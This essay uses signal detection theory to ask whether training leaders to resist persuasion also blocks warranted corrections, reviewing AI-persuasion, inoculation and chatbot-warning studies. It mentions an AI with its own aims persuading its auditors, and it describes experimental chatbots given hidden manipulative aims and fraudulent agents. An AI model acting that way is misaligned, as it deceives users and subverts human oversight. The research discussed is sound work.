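# Whether hardening leaders against persuasion also blocks warranted changes of mind

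## Being misled and missing a correction: two errors and how to measure them

Persuasion is the attempt to change what someone believes or decides through arguments, information or appeals to feeling. Powerful people attract a good deal of it, and hardening means making them more difficult to persuade. Trainers can teach them to spot manipulation, and staff can warn them about particular visitors. Leaders can also bind themselves to a rule in advance or get into the habit of distrusting whoever brings an argument. Both sound and manipulative arguments come to a leader from someone trying to change her mind, so a measure that blocks one kind may block the other.

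The head of a company that builds advanced AI has a settled policy that no new model goes out until an outside team has finished testing it. A colleague makes a strong argument for cutting the tests short, saying that they repeat earlier ones and that the delay leaves customers on an older model with a security flaw. His bonus may depend on the release date, but he could still be right. She makes an unwarranted concession if she gives way when her policy was correct, and a missed correction if she holds firm when it was mistaken. She wants any change of mind to be warranted, meaning that she makes it because the reasons support it, whoever offered them.

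Being misled and missing a correction can feel alike to a leader at the time, but they tend to look different afterwards. People notice a bad release and ask who talked her into it. Few go back over the arguments she turned down, so a missed correction often goes unnoticed. A leader (or her trainer) who learns only from visible mistakes will therefore drift towards hardening.

### The people in question and the persuaders they face

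The small group of people who direct powerful AI includes executives and directors of the companies that build the most capable systems, ministers and officials who regulate or buy them, and military commanders who use them. At a lower level, it includes the engineers and auditors who decide whether a system is safe enough to keep running. All these people have always had to deal with lobbyists, rivals and ambitious subordinates. Now they also have to deal with AI systems that argue well, and there is good evidence of how persuasive those systems are in text conversations.

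Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader, and rated the proposal again. The persuader was either a person or a leading AI model, and participants were not told which. A typical conversation took 14 minutes. The researchers compared the resulting shift in opinion with the shift among people who had chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

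Ordinary online workers moved opinion by 4.7 points, 8.2 points less than the AI. Before the first experiment, the researchers also held a tournament among 1,154 such workers and invited roughly the best tenth to compete against the AI. These workers moved opinion by 7.2 points, 5.6 less than the AI. The same experiment included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, 4.6 less than the AI. Professional canvassers trailed the AI by 5.9 points. Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by one point, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

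The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to zero only when the researchers slowed it to the pace of a human typist and held its messages to human length. These limits cut the number of checkable factual claims it made from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims correlated very closely with the persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims correlated with it less closely. Participants were also poor judges of accuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up.

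In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

The participants were online volunteers talking to strangers in writing, with at most a pound at stake, unlike a chief executive who has legal advisers and documents to consult. The effects also faded over time. When the researchers surveyed people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero. This is less reassuring for leaders, because a decision signed the same afternoon remains in force after the conviction behind it fades. Expertise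 does not clearly protect against persuasion either. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who were relatively knowledgeable.

Hackenburg and colleagues note that an AI system with aims of its own could try to persuade the people who audit it. They also note that where both sides of a dispute have the best available AI, leverage passes to whoever builds and controls the systems, because they can decide which positions a model will argue for. People with that leverage are worth persuading, so we should expect proposals to protect them. To learn how such protection affects good arguments, we need to measure both errors together, being misled and missing a warranted correction.

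### Hits, misses and false alarms

Engineers developed signal detection theory in the 1940s for problems such as a radar operator deciding whether a blip is an aircraft or noise, and psychologists later adopted it. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) illustrates it with a commuter who looks at the sky each morning to decide whether to drive or cycle. Driving on a rainy day is a hit, and cycling on a rainy day is a miss. Driving on a dry day is a false alarm, and cycling on a dry day is a correct rejection.

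A leader needs to detect which challenges deserve to succeed. Accepting a warranted challenge is a hit, and rejecting one is a miss, or missed correction. Accepting an unwarranted challenge is a false alarm, or unwarranted concession, and rejecting one is a correct rejection. A false alarm here means that the leader was taken in by manipulation, not that the leader was too quick to suspect it. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) sort concessions in the same way in *Correction or Manipulation?*, which tests how AI agents respond to users who push back.

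Two rates then describe the leader. The hit rate H is the share of warranted challenges that she accepts, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of unwarranted challenges that she accepts. From them come two further numbers:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0, a rate of 84% becomes about 1, and a rate of 16% becomes about −1.

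The formulas assume that every challenge leaves the leader with some degree of conviction that the challenger is right, and that she gives way when her conviction passes a certain threshold. Warranted challenges produce more conviction on average, but some are clumsy and some unwarranted ones are well argued, so the model represents the two sets as overlapping bell curves of equal width. If she accepts 84% of warranted challenges, the threshold must lie one standard deviation below the centre of the warranted curve. Her false-alarm rate fixes the distance from the threshold to the centre of the unwarranted curve in the same way. Subtracting the second signed distance from the first gives d′, the gap between the two centres. It measures discrimination, or how much more readily she accepts warranted challenges than unwarranted ones. The position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between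 the centres is c, which measures response bias, her overall readiness to accept any challenge. A negative c means that she gives way easily, and a positive c means that she is reluctant.

Sensitivity is also harder to change than the threshold. Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024) note in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* that factors such as the quality of the evidence and the observer's own faculties constrain sensitivity, while the threshold is largely under the observer's control. One would therefore expect hardening to act mostly on the threshold, since a leader can decide to be tougher but can't understand the test results better just by deciding to.

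Measuring either error requires knowing which challenges were warranted, and in a leader's work that may take years to become clear, if it ever does. Experimenters avoid this problem by using questions with definite answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered 30 puzzles in physics, probability, logic and general fact, then discussed some of them with an AI assistant that argued for an assigned answer. One group's assistant was always right and another's was always wrong. When the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation, participants learned whether to trust their assistant: they relied on the always-right one 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. If reliance on the always-right assistant is a hit and reliance on the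 always-wrong one is a false alarm, discrimination (d′) is about 1.2 with feedback. Without feedback, participants relied slightly more on the wrong assistant, though Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive. These puzzles differ greatly from a decision on whether to release a model, but leaders are more often in the position of the participants who had no feedback.

### A hundred challenges

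Suppose a leader hears 100 challenges to her policies over a year, and 20 of them are warranted. At first, she accepts 80% of the warranted challenges and 40% of the unwarranted ones, so she misses 4 corrections and makes 32 unwarranted concessions. The z values of these acceptance rates are 0.84 and −0.25, so d′ is about 1.1 and c is about −0.3.

Her staff now send her on a course. If it only makes her tougher, her discrimination (d′) stays at 1.1 and her threshold rises to c = 0.3. The formulas, worked backwards, then give acceptance rates of about 60% for warranted challenges and 20% for unwarranted ones, so she misses about 8 corrections and makes about 16 unwarranted concessions. If the course instead teaches her to tell good challenges from bad ones, her d′ rises to 2 and she still accepts 80% of warranted challenges. Her false-alarm rate is then about 12%, so she misses 4 corrections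 and makes about 10 unwarranted concessions.

| | d′ | c | Missed corrections (of 20) | Unwarranted concessions (of 80) | Cost if both errors cost 1 | Cost if a missed correction costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 1.1 | −0.3 | 4 | 32 | 36 | 72 |
| Higher threshold | 1.1 | 0.3 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 96 |
| Better discrimination | 2.0 | 0.2 | 4 | 10 | 14 | 50 |

Better discrimination between good and bad arguments gives the best result both when the two errors are equally bad and when a missed correction is ten times as bad as an unwarranted concession. Making a leader tougher lowers her weighted error total from 36 to 24 in the first case but raises it from 72 to 96 in the second. A course that only raises her threshold for changing her mind does harm once a missed correction is more than four times as bad as an unwarranted concession.

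The share of challenges that are warranted matters as much as the weight given to each type of error. If 50 of the 100 had been warranted and both errors counted equally, she would have made 30 errors before the toughening course and 30 after it, with missed corrections replacing an equal number of unwarranted concessions. If only 20 were warranted, a leader who refused every challenge would make 20 errors, fewer than the tougher leader's 24. That result is a reason to reject equal weighting rather than to stop listening, because if a missed correction counts ten times as much as an unwarranted concession, refusing everything gives a weighted total of 200.

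How much each error matters depends on the decision the leader faces. If someone urges her to publish a model's weights, the numerical parameters that let anyone run it, an unwarranted concession is very harmful because she can never take them back. If someone urges her to halt a training run because a safety test was faulty, giving way needlessly may delay the work by a few weeks, while missing a correction could be the worst mistake of her career. She should be hard to persuade in the first case and easy to persuade in the second, but a course that changes her general resistance to persuasion changes it in the same direction in both.

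### Where the threshold should sit

Signal detection theory includes a rule for the best threshold, and the argument behind it is short. When a challenge leaves the leader with a given degree of conviction, she should accept it if the expected cost of refusing exceeds the expected cost of giving way. The expected cost of refusing is the probability that the challenge is warranted times the cost of a missed correction. The expected cost of giving way is the probability that it is unwarranted times the cost of an unwarranted concession. Rearranged, this means that she should accept once her conviction is at least β times as likely to come from a warranted challenge as from an unwarranted one, where

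β = (odds that a challenge is unwarranted) × (cost of an unwarranted concession ÷ cost of a missed correction)

With two bell curves of equal width, the point at which this holds satisfies

ln β = d′c, or c = ln β ÷ d′

Meyer and Kuchar (2020) give the rule in this form in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*. They measure the loss from each error relative to what the correct response would have yielded.

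For the leader before her course, the odds that a challenge is unwarranted are 80 to 20, or 4. If the two errors are equally bad, β is 4 and the best threshold is about 1.3. She would accept only about a quarter of the warranted challenges and 3% of the unwarranted ones, making about 18 errors per 100 challenges. If a missed correction is ten times as bad as a wrongly accepted challenge, β falls to 0.4 and the best threshold is about −0.8. She would accept 92% of warranted challenges and 61% of unwarranted ones, for a weighted error total of about 66 per 100 challenges. Her starting threshold of −0.3 was already too high for those stakes, and a course in toughness would raise it further.

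Because the rule divides by d′, the same odds and costs push a poor judge of arguments to a more extreme threshold than a good judge. Someone who can barely tell sound challenges from unsound ones has little choice but to adopt a general policy of yielding or refusing.

Suppose that the 20 warranted challenges arrive among 400 instead of 100, because bad arguments have become easy to produce. Even if missing a correction is still ten times as bad as being misled, the best threshold rises to about 0.6, and at that threshold she accepts slightly fewer than half of the warranted challenges. Someone who wanted her to stop listening could therefore get part of the way there by sending her enough bad arguments, without persuading her of anything, even if she sets her threshold correctly.

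People do not follow the rule closely. Meyer and Kuchar review many experiments, from laboratory detection tasks to factory inspection and reading dental images, in which people moved their thresholds too little when the odds or payoffs changed. Researchers call this "sluggish beta". If leaders behave the same way, one who has learned to be tough during a hostile campaign may well stay too tough when it ends.

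A threshold is also best only for a particular goal, as Maniscalco and colleagues insist, so it matters whose costs go into the ratio. A chief executive who reverses a public commitment suffers some embarrassment whether or not the reversal was right, and that embarrassment hardly affects anyone else. If she weighs it, she will set her threshold higher than the public would want.

### Reading a fall in persuasion

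Suppose the people who ran the course report only how often she accepted a challenge. Before the course, she accepted 48 out of 100. If the course only raised her threshold, she accepts 28 afterwards. If it improved her discrimination, she accepts 26. These totals are nearly identical, but in the first case she also rejects four corrections that she would have accepted before the course.

Testing the leader only on manipulative arguments cannot show whether she has become better at telling warranted challenges from unwarranted ones or just less willing to accept either. Better discrimination cut her false-alarm rate from 40% to 12%, but a higher threshold alone could produce the same cut. With d′ still at 1.1 and c at about 0.6, she would accept 12% of unwarranted challenges and only 47% of warranted ones.

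*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* describes survey experiments in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, which suggest that fact-checks and media-literacy tips can make people warier of true information as well as false. *Beyond Belief* (2026) reports that most such interventions shift response bias more than discrimination in language models. Studies can report the two separately. The meta-analysis *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, which covers 194,438 participants, gives one figure for how well people tell true news from false and another for how far they lean towards disbelief.

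A fair trial of a course for leaders would need both warranted and unwarranted challenges, equally well made. If the warranted ones are blunt memos and the unwarranted ones are polished appeals, a participant can score well by rejecting whatever is polished. Basta and colleagues address this by putting the same pressure on an agent whether the user is right or wrong. The trial would also need to be large. With 20 warranted challenges, a fall from 16 acceptances to 12 could easily be chance, so one leader's decisions over a year would be too few to show whether the course had helped her.

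## What inoculation and media-literacy training do to belief in true claims

A course to harden leaders would probably start from the methods psychologists use to protect the public against misinformation, since researchers have tested these on tens of thousands of people. Media-literacy training gives people general tips for judging news, such as looking at who published a story. Inoculation gives them a small dose of manipulation in advance and explains what is wrong with it. Both can make people less willing to believe false claims, but researchers disagree about whether people become better at telling true claims from false ones or simply believe less of everything.

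### How inoculation works

The psychologist William McGuire developed inoculation in the 1960s, when Americans worried that enemy troops might brainwash captured soldiers, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Stopping the Spread of Misinformation*. He borrowed the idea from medicine. A vaccine can contain a weakened virus that prompts the body to make antibodies against the real one. McGuire expected that people who had encountered weak arguments against a belief they held would likewise resist stronger ones later.

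According to *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, an inoculation message combines a forewarning that someone may try to manipulate people with a certain claim and a refutation that explains in advance why the claim is false. The forewarning produces what researchers call threat, the recognition that one's position is open to attack, which prompts people to prepare their defences. More threat does not necessarily mean more resistance. *The Role of Humor in Inoculation Theory* suggests that there only has to be enough threat to start the process.

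Some inoculations address a single claim, and others teach people to recognize techniques common in false claims, such as emotional manipulation, faulty logic and conspiratorial reasoning. For the chief executive who insists on outside testing, a single-claim inoculation might read: "Colleagues will tell you that these tests only repeat earlier ones. They don't, because the outside team uses methods that ours lacks." If that is true, the inoculation protects her well against a false objection. But if the outside team really is repeating earlier work, the same message strengthens her mistaken belief before she has heard the case against it.

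The single-claim method therefore depends on the trainer knowing the right answer. McGuire could assume he did because he worked with beliefs that nearly everyone in a culture takes for granted, but a leader's policies are seldom as certain to be right. Teaching people to recognize faulty kinds of argument looks safer, because the trainer doesn't have to take a side on any decision.

### How learning about falsehood can cost belief in truth

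Teaching people to spot manipulation techniques can still lower their belief in true claims, partly by raising their estimate of how much of what they hear is false. The more unwarranted challenges a leader expects, the more convinced she should want to be before accepting one. Suppose a leader accepts 80% of warranted challenges and 40% of unwarranted ones, and a course raises her estimate of the share of challenges that are unwarranted from the correct 80% to 90%. If she adjusts fully, by the rule for the best threshold, her threshold for accepting a challenge rises by about 0.7. She then accepts only about 54% of warranted challenges and 16% of unwarranted ones, although she judges arguments no better than before. The adjustment would be right if the course had given her the correct figure, but a trainer is unlikely to know it.

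The warning signs can also mislead. A sign helps only if it is more common in manipulative messages than in honest ones. Trainers often teach people to look out for emotional wording, but an engineer who has watched a safety test fail may well sound alarmed too. Suppose 60% of manipulative appeals and 50% of honest warnings use emotional language. Such language should then barely affect a leader's judgement, and if the course has taught her to dismiss whatever sounds emotional, she will dismiss half of the honest warnings.

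### A second look at two games

The dispute centres on Bad News and Go Viral!, two online games in which players learn the techniques of misinformation by using them. In the original experiments, people rated the reliability or manipulativeness of true and fake news items before and after playing. Most of the experiments included a control group that played Tetris or did nothing. The researchers compared average ratings. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed data from five of these studies in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, measuring discrimination and response bias separately.

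They used receiver operating characteristic (ROC) analysis, which is related to d′ but does not assume that true and false items produce bell curves of equal width. If people rate items from 1 to 7 for reliability, an analyst can first count only the 7s as "true", then the 6s and 7s, and so on down the scale. Each cut-off gives a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, and the pairs trace a curve. People who only become more sceptical move along the same curve, while people who get better at telling true from false move to a curve that bows further towards perfect performance.

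When the true and fake items were comparable, players rated everything as more false than before and got no better at telling the two apart. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham point out that players might have raised their threshold for calling an item true, or all the items might have come to seem less credible while the threshold stayed the same. A leader could correct a raised threshold by resolving to be more open. But if every argument now seems weaker to her, she may not notice that anything needs correcting.

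Modirrousta-Galian and Higham also argue that disbelieving the truth can do more damage than believing a falsehood. For example, someone who rejects sound evidence about COVID-19 vaccines may go unvaccinated, while someone who thinks 5G towers cause the disease may vandalise a tower. However, their analysis covered only five studies of two games, and they did not preregister it (publicly commit to their methods beforehand).

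### Fact-checks, tips and news coverage

General warnings can have the same side effect as inoculation. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham cite an experiment by other researchers in which a general warning about misleading content on social media lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones. In the survey experiments in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, 6,127 participants either saw two posts on a mock Facebook page, in one of six versions, or joined a control group. Everyone then rated the accuracy of three true and two false statements on a four-point scale. The table shows the statistically clear changes in average rating compared with the control group.

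| What participants saw | False claims, US | True claims, US | True claims, Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-check stressing who made the false claim | −0.35 | −0.11 | no clear change |
| Fact-check stressing the claim itself | −0.37 | no clear change | −0.16 |
| Tips for spotting misinformation | −0.14 | no clear change | no clear change |
| Tips for spotting partisan bias | no clear change | −0.10 | −0.16 |
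| News coverage of misinformation | −0.14 | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| News coverage adding that misinformation is not widespread | −0.27 | −0.13 | −0.14 |

Most versions lowered belief in true claims, but ordinary tips for spotting misinformation, the version closest to a standard literacy course, did not clearly lower it in either country. The tips on partisan bias did, although the researchers had designed them to avoid this. In Hong Kong, no version clearly affected belief in true or false claims. When the researchers surveyed the American participants again a week later, all the effects had disappeared.

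Even a small loss of belief in true claims can outweigh a larger loss of belief in false ones if people see many more true claims. In the United States, the fact-check that stressed who had made the false claim lowered ratings of false claims by a little over three times as much as ratings of true ones. If losing a point of belief in a true claim does as much harm as losing a point in a false claim does good, that fact-check does more harm than good to anyone who sees four or more true claims for every false one, as most people probably do. Leaders may see a different mix, since many of the arguments they hear come from people who want something.

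### Thirty-three experiments on the other side

Proponents of inoculation replied with a much larger analysis. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. In these experiments, games and videos both helped people, on average, to distinguish reliable from unreliable news, and neither increased response bias.

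This is good evidence, and it is hard to reconcile with the five-study result. The psychologist Tom Stafford notes in *Helping people spot misinformation* that the team preregistered its analysis and published its data and code. He moved towards thinking that inoculation works, with one reservation. All 33 experiments came from the same extended research group, so any flaw they share would affect the average however many people took part. For instance, the fake items might all carry clear signs of being false that real misinformation lacks.

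Stafford also treats the three-country experiments as independent confirmation that inoculation only makes people more sceptical. They can't confirm that, because they tested fact-checks, tips and news coverage, not inoculation.

### Why the analyses disagree

The choice of test items probably explains much of the disagreement. Suppose every fake item in a test uses emotional language or a fake expert, while every true item is a flat report. Someone who has learned to notice those techniques will score better, and a signal detection analysis will correctly record better discrimination. The same person may do worse than before when the false items are calmly worded and the true ones are emotional. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found no gain in discrimination when the true and fake items were comparable. Simchon and colleagues found a gain for reliable and unreliable news, and they describe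 the aim as telling credible content from manipulative content. Manipulative content can be true, however, and a leader mostly needs to know whether a challenge is sound.

*Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone* (2024) reports five experiments on a video that teaches people to spot emotional language. Viewers got better at identifying emotional manipulation but no better at telling true content from false, according to a summary by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. They did get better at telling true from false when the researchers also prompted them to think about accuracy before the video. The researchers suspect that people on social media often don't consider whether a post is true. A leader who learned only to notice emotional pressure could likewise become very good at this without considering whether the person applying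 the pressure was right.

Inoculation videos do not always spread doubt, either. In *Development and validation of six inoculation videos that prebunk manipulation tactics*, Biddlestone, Roozenbeek and colleagues assigned 1,583 people to a control group or to watch short videos about polarising language, conspiracy theories or fake experts. All three videos helped people detect the relevant kind of manipulative content without changing how they saw content that was not manipulative, but only the polarisation video clearly improved their ability to tell the two apart.

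Most of these tests also tell people to look for manipulation. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, accept that inoculated people recognise manipulation techniques better when asked to. They doubted that the skill would carry over to ordinary browsing, and the limited effect they found in a feed supports that doubt. A leader reading memos between meetings is more like someone scrolling through a feed than someone taking a test.

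The choice of score can also make greater wariness look like better judgement. Many studies report discernment, the average rating of true news minus the average rating of false news. Altay and Pfänder, in *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation*, object that this score mixes discrimination with response bias. For example, a credulous group with a d′ of 1.1 might accept 94% of true items and 67% of false ones, a difference of 27 points. If training made them warier without improving their judgement, they might accept 71% of true items and 29% of false ones. The difference would rise to 42 points, which looks like a large gain in discernment, but d′ would still be 1.1.

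Some large reviews do not measure whether training reduces belief in true claims. *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation* pools 40 studies with 85,373 participants, but measures only how credible people find misleading content and how likely they say they are to share it. Both measures would improve even if participants had stopped believing anything. Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation*, report "serious concerns" about another widely cited review, which the American Psychological Association's statement relies on.

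### Reanalyses by other teams

*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, a preprint, applies signal detection theory to each participant's answers in 30 experiments with 30,530 participants. Its results resemble those of Modirrousta-Galian and Higham. Media-literacy training, inoculation and an exercise in writing letters to elders all made participants stricter about accepting claims as true without improving their discrimination between true and false claims. Prompts to think about accuracy had no significant effect on either measure. Paying people for correct answers improved their discrimination without changing their threshold.

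The preprint's evidence on inoculation is weaker than its total sample suggests. According to its supporting tables, only 729 people in the main analysis received inoculation, compared with 5,015 who received media-literacy training. An extended analysis raised the inoculation figure to 2,711. To make the rating scales comparable, the team also had to discard midpoint answers on some scales and exclude participants with missing values, losing about 28% of its participants overall. Its finding on inoculation therefore rests on far fewer people than that of Simchon and colleagues, while its finding on media literacy is better supported.

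The preprint's summary also mentions that discrimination had improved after three to four weeks, but practice with the test, or a change in who came back for the follow-up, would explain this better than inoculation does. In the supporting tables, the control groups improved by about 0.18 on the d′ scale at four weeks, and inoculated people did about 0.22 worse than that.

Altay and Pfänder, who have no stake in inoculation, plan to reanalyse the whole field, again from individual answers. *Belief in & interventions against misinformation* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) lists the 13 experiments they had processed by June 2025, with 18,654 participants in total. Four tested media-literacy training, and the others tested measures such as warning labels and asking people to suppress their emotional reactions to headlines. None tested inoculation, so this work can't yet settle the dispute over the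 games. At that stage, they concluded that it was "not (yet) clear" whether such measures help people tell true claims from false ones or just make them more sceptical.

Inoculation probably does teach people to recognise the techniques it covers. Whether it also helps them judge truth depends on how reliably those techniques indicate falsehood in the material they later encounter. Some studies seem to show a risk of general doubt and others do not, and the difference may depend on the audience. The Jakarta Post's *Can prebunking outpace fake news* (2025) describes an experiment in which advance training improved detection of fake news overall but sometimes made people with a strong conspiracy mentality more sceptical of true news. Such training may make leaders who already suspect that everyone around them has an agenda worse at recognising true claims.

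### People already doubt true news more than they believe false news

Whether a little extra scepticism is welcome depends on how sceptical people already are. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* combines 303 estimates from 67 articles and 40 countries. People rated true news as more accurate than false news in 298 of the estimates, and the average gap was large, at 1.12 standard deviations. They tended to err towards disbelief. Their ratings of true news were further from the ideal than their ratings of false news, by an average of 0.32 standard deviations, although the direction was reversed in about a third of the estimates. Pfänder and Altay conclude that there is more room to increase acceptance of true news than to reduce acceptance of false news.

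Political loyalty strongly affected this tendency. People showed no clear excess of scepticism towards news that suited their own side, but they were more sceptical of news that suited the other side, by 0.78 standard deviations, although they were about equally good at telling true from false in both cases.

Fact-checkers chose the false items in these studies, and false stories that fact-checkers pick up may be easier to recognise than those they miss. Many of the studies also presented the news as Facebook posts, which people trust less than news websites. Earlier research found the opposite tendency in conversation, where people tend to believe what they hear, perhaps because most of what they are told is true.

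### Police officers who learned to spot lies

Police interviewing is a closer parallel to a leader's work, because officers have to decide whether the person in front of them is honest. Many police forces have trained officers to look for signs of deception in a suspect's manner and speech. Meissner and Kassin (2002), in *He's Guilty!*, applied signal detection theory to studies of how well people tell true statements from false ones, and found that training and experience made people more likely to call a statement a lie without making them more accurate.

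The reliability of the signs probably explains this result. Most of the verbal and non-verbal signs that people use to detect lies are unreliable, and *Spotting false news and doubting true news* reports that people detect lies no better than chance. Teaching an officer to watch for a useless sign gives him more occasions to suspect people without making him more accurate. Signs of false news can be more reliable, since outlets that people distrust do tend to publish more false stories. A course that taught leaders to read advisers' body language, or to hear ambition in their voices, would resemble the police training more than the news training.

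### What carries over to leaders

In nearly all the news experiments, participants rated short items written by strangers. Their reputations were not at stake, and believing an item committed them to nothing. A leader who hears a challenge usually has a decision to defend, perhaps one she announced in public and other people have spent months carrying out. The nearest equivalent in these studies is news that suits the other political side, which people rejected more readily whether or not it was true. If leaders respond to challenges in the same way, training them to be suspicious would make them more reluctant to change their minds in cases where they are already too reluctant.

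However, a leader who relies on a trusted deputy may start closer to the credulity people show in conversation, and could benefit from a higher threshold for accepting claims. Gawronski, Nahon and Ng argue in *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions* that people fall for misinformation for different reasons and that interventions should fit the reason. For leaders, this would mean finding out, before choosing a training course, whether someone gives way too easily, holds out too long or can't tell good arguments from bad. The same leader may well do all three, depending on who is speaking.

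If a modest reward for correct answers helps survey participants tell true claims from false ones, they were already able to do better and had not been trying hard enough. Leaders have far more at stake than these participants, but they are not always rewarded for being right. An executive whose board praises consistency has a reason to reject a warranted challenge even if she sees its merits, and teaching her about manipulation gives her a respectable way to do so.

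One encouraging finding comes from PsyPost's *A simple cognitive vaccine can make you more resistant to misinformation*, which reports that logic-based inoculation, which teaches people to recognise bad reasoning, also increased actively open-minded thinking, the habit of looking for evidence against one's own view and taking it seriously. A course that had this effect on leaders would help them accept corrections as well as resist manipulation. However, the participants were considering other people's claims, and it is easier to be open-minded about those than about a decision one has already made.

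## Whether warnings about AI persuaders also block accurate AI arguments

Most of the training in the news experiments prepared people for short items that can't respond to them. A chatbot can answer every objection and tailor its case to the person, so people may need another kind of protection. The simplest is a warning before the conversation starts. In three studies from 2026, people who received a warning, a short tutorial or live alerts moved less towards whatever an AI was arguing for. Leaders also need to know whether these measures make people less likely to move towards correct arguments, but there is much less evidence on that.

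### Warnings against a one-sided AI

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Some participants first read a paragraph explaining that AI models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. Everyone then chatted for at least three exchanges with an AI instructed to change their views. In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 argued about housing policy. In the second, Grok 4.5 argued about one of 15 political questions, such as whether the country would have fewer problems if it put more emphasis on traditional family ties. The AI argued against the participant's starting position, or in a randomly chosen direction if the participant started near the middle.

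The warning cut the average change in opinion by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). Some participants in the second experiment also learned which way the AI would argue, but this made no detectable difference.

Measured in points, the warning reduced the shift in opinion by about 2 on a 100-point scale, compared with an average shift of 8.4 in the groups without a warning. That is a cut of about a quarter rather than a half, presumably because the two calculations weight the topics differently. But some of the 8.4 points may not be persuasion. People who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one the second time, and the AI was pushing most of them in that direction anyway. A warning couldn't remove that part of the shift, so it may have removed a larger share of the real persuasion than the percentages suggest.

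Trust in generative AI fell by 0.8 points out of 100, too little to distinguish from chance. Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that the warning protected people against political persuasion without putting them off AI in general. But people can still trust chatbots in general while discounting everything they hear in the one conversation that came with a warning, including accurate corrections.

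The experiments can't show how often warnings blocked warranted changes of mind because, as Orchinik and Rand point out, political questions like these usually have reasonably compelling arguments on both sides. Nobody can say whether a participant who moved five points towards denser housing was right to do so. The results therefore show that warned people were persuaded less, but not whether their judgment was any better.

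In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) asked 488 people to seek advice from a chatbot on a subject they felt unsure about. The chatbot had a hidden and harmful aim, such as nudging someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions, so resisting it was clearly the right response. About half the participants used an interface called DISARM, which warned them after the chatbot's third reply that it could be manipulative. From then on, a tag under each manipulative reply named the kind of pressure used (emotional, cognitive or social). Participants who clicked a tag saw the manipulative phrase highlighted, with an explanation of how the tactic might be working on them and what hidden aim it might serve.

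Without these alerts, people's beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim on a 100-point scale. With them, they moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. The alerts named the right tactic far more reliably than any real system could at present, because the chatbot had to choose a tactic and an aim before writing each reply, and DISARM displayed its choice. The researchers also tried the more realistic method of having a language model infer the tactics from the text alone. Its labels hardly agreed with those of two human annotators, who agreed only moderately with each other.

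A detector of that quality would flag a lot of honest advice. Smith and colleagues could not measure how flags affect people's response to honest advice, because every participant faced the manipulative chatbot. Some results suggest that the suspicion spread, however. People who saw the alerts rated the chatbot as less capable as well as less ethical. After the researchers had revealed the hidden aim to everyone, both groups trusted AI assistants in general less than before, and belief that assistants have their users' best interests in mind had fallen further among people who had seen the alerts.

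People with DISARM asked for sources or proof in only 21 of their 1,927 messages, about 1%. They argued with the substance of the advice in 28% and carried on without any resistance in about 40%. These counts include messages sent before the first notice, which were up to three of the eight or so that each person sent. The same alert about an AI adviser probably won't by itself lead an executive to ask for evidence, and without evidence she has no good way to tell which advice is sound.

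### A charity and a fraud

The third study did include a persuader with a good cause. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) presents LLMimic, a 15-minute tutorial in which people play the part of a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in training. They predict the next word, imitate model answers, and then choose between answers according to what people prefer. Along the way they see examples of manipulation and write persuasive messages. The control group watched a video on the history of AI.

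Each of the 274 participants then interacted with one of three AI agents. One asked for donations to Save the Children. Another tried to get money out of them by any means and for no stated cause, as a fraudster would. The third helped them book a hotel in New York and highlighted certain hotels as "Featured". No real money changed hands, but the researchers asked participants to act as if it did.

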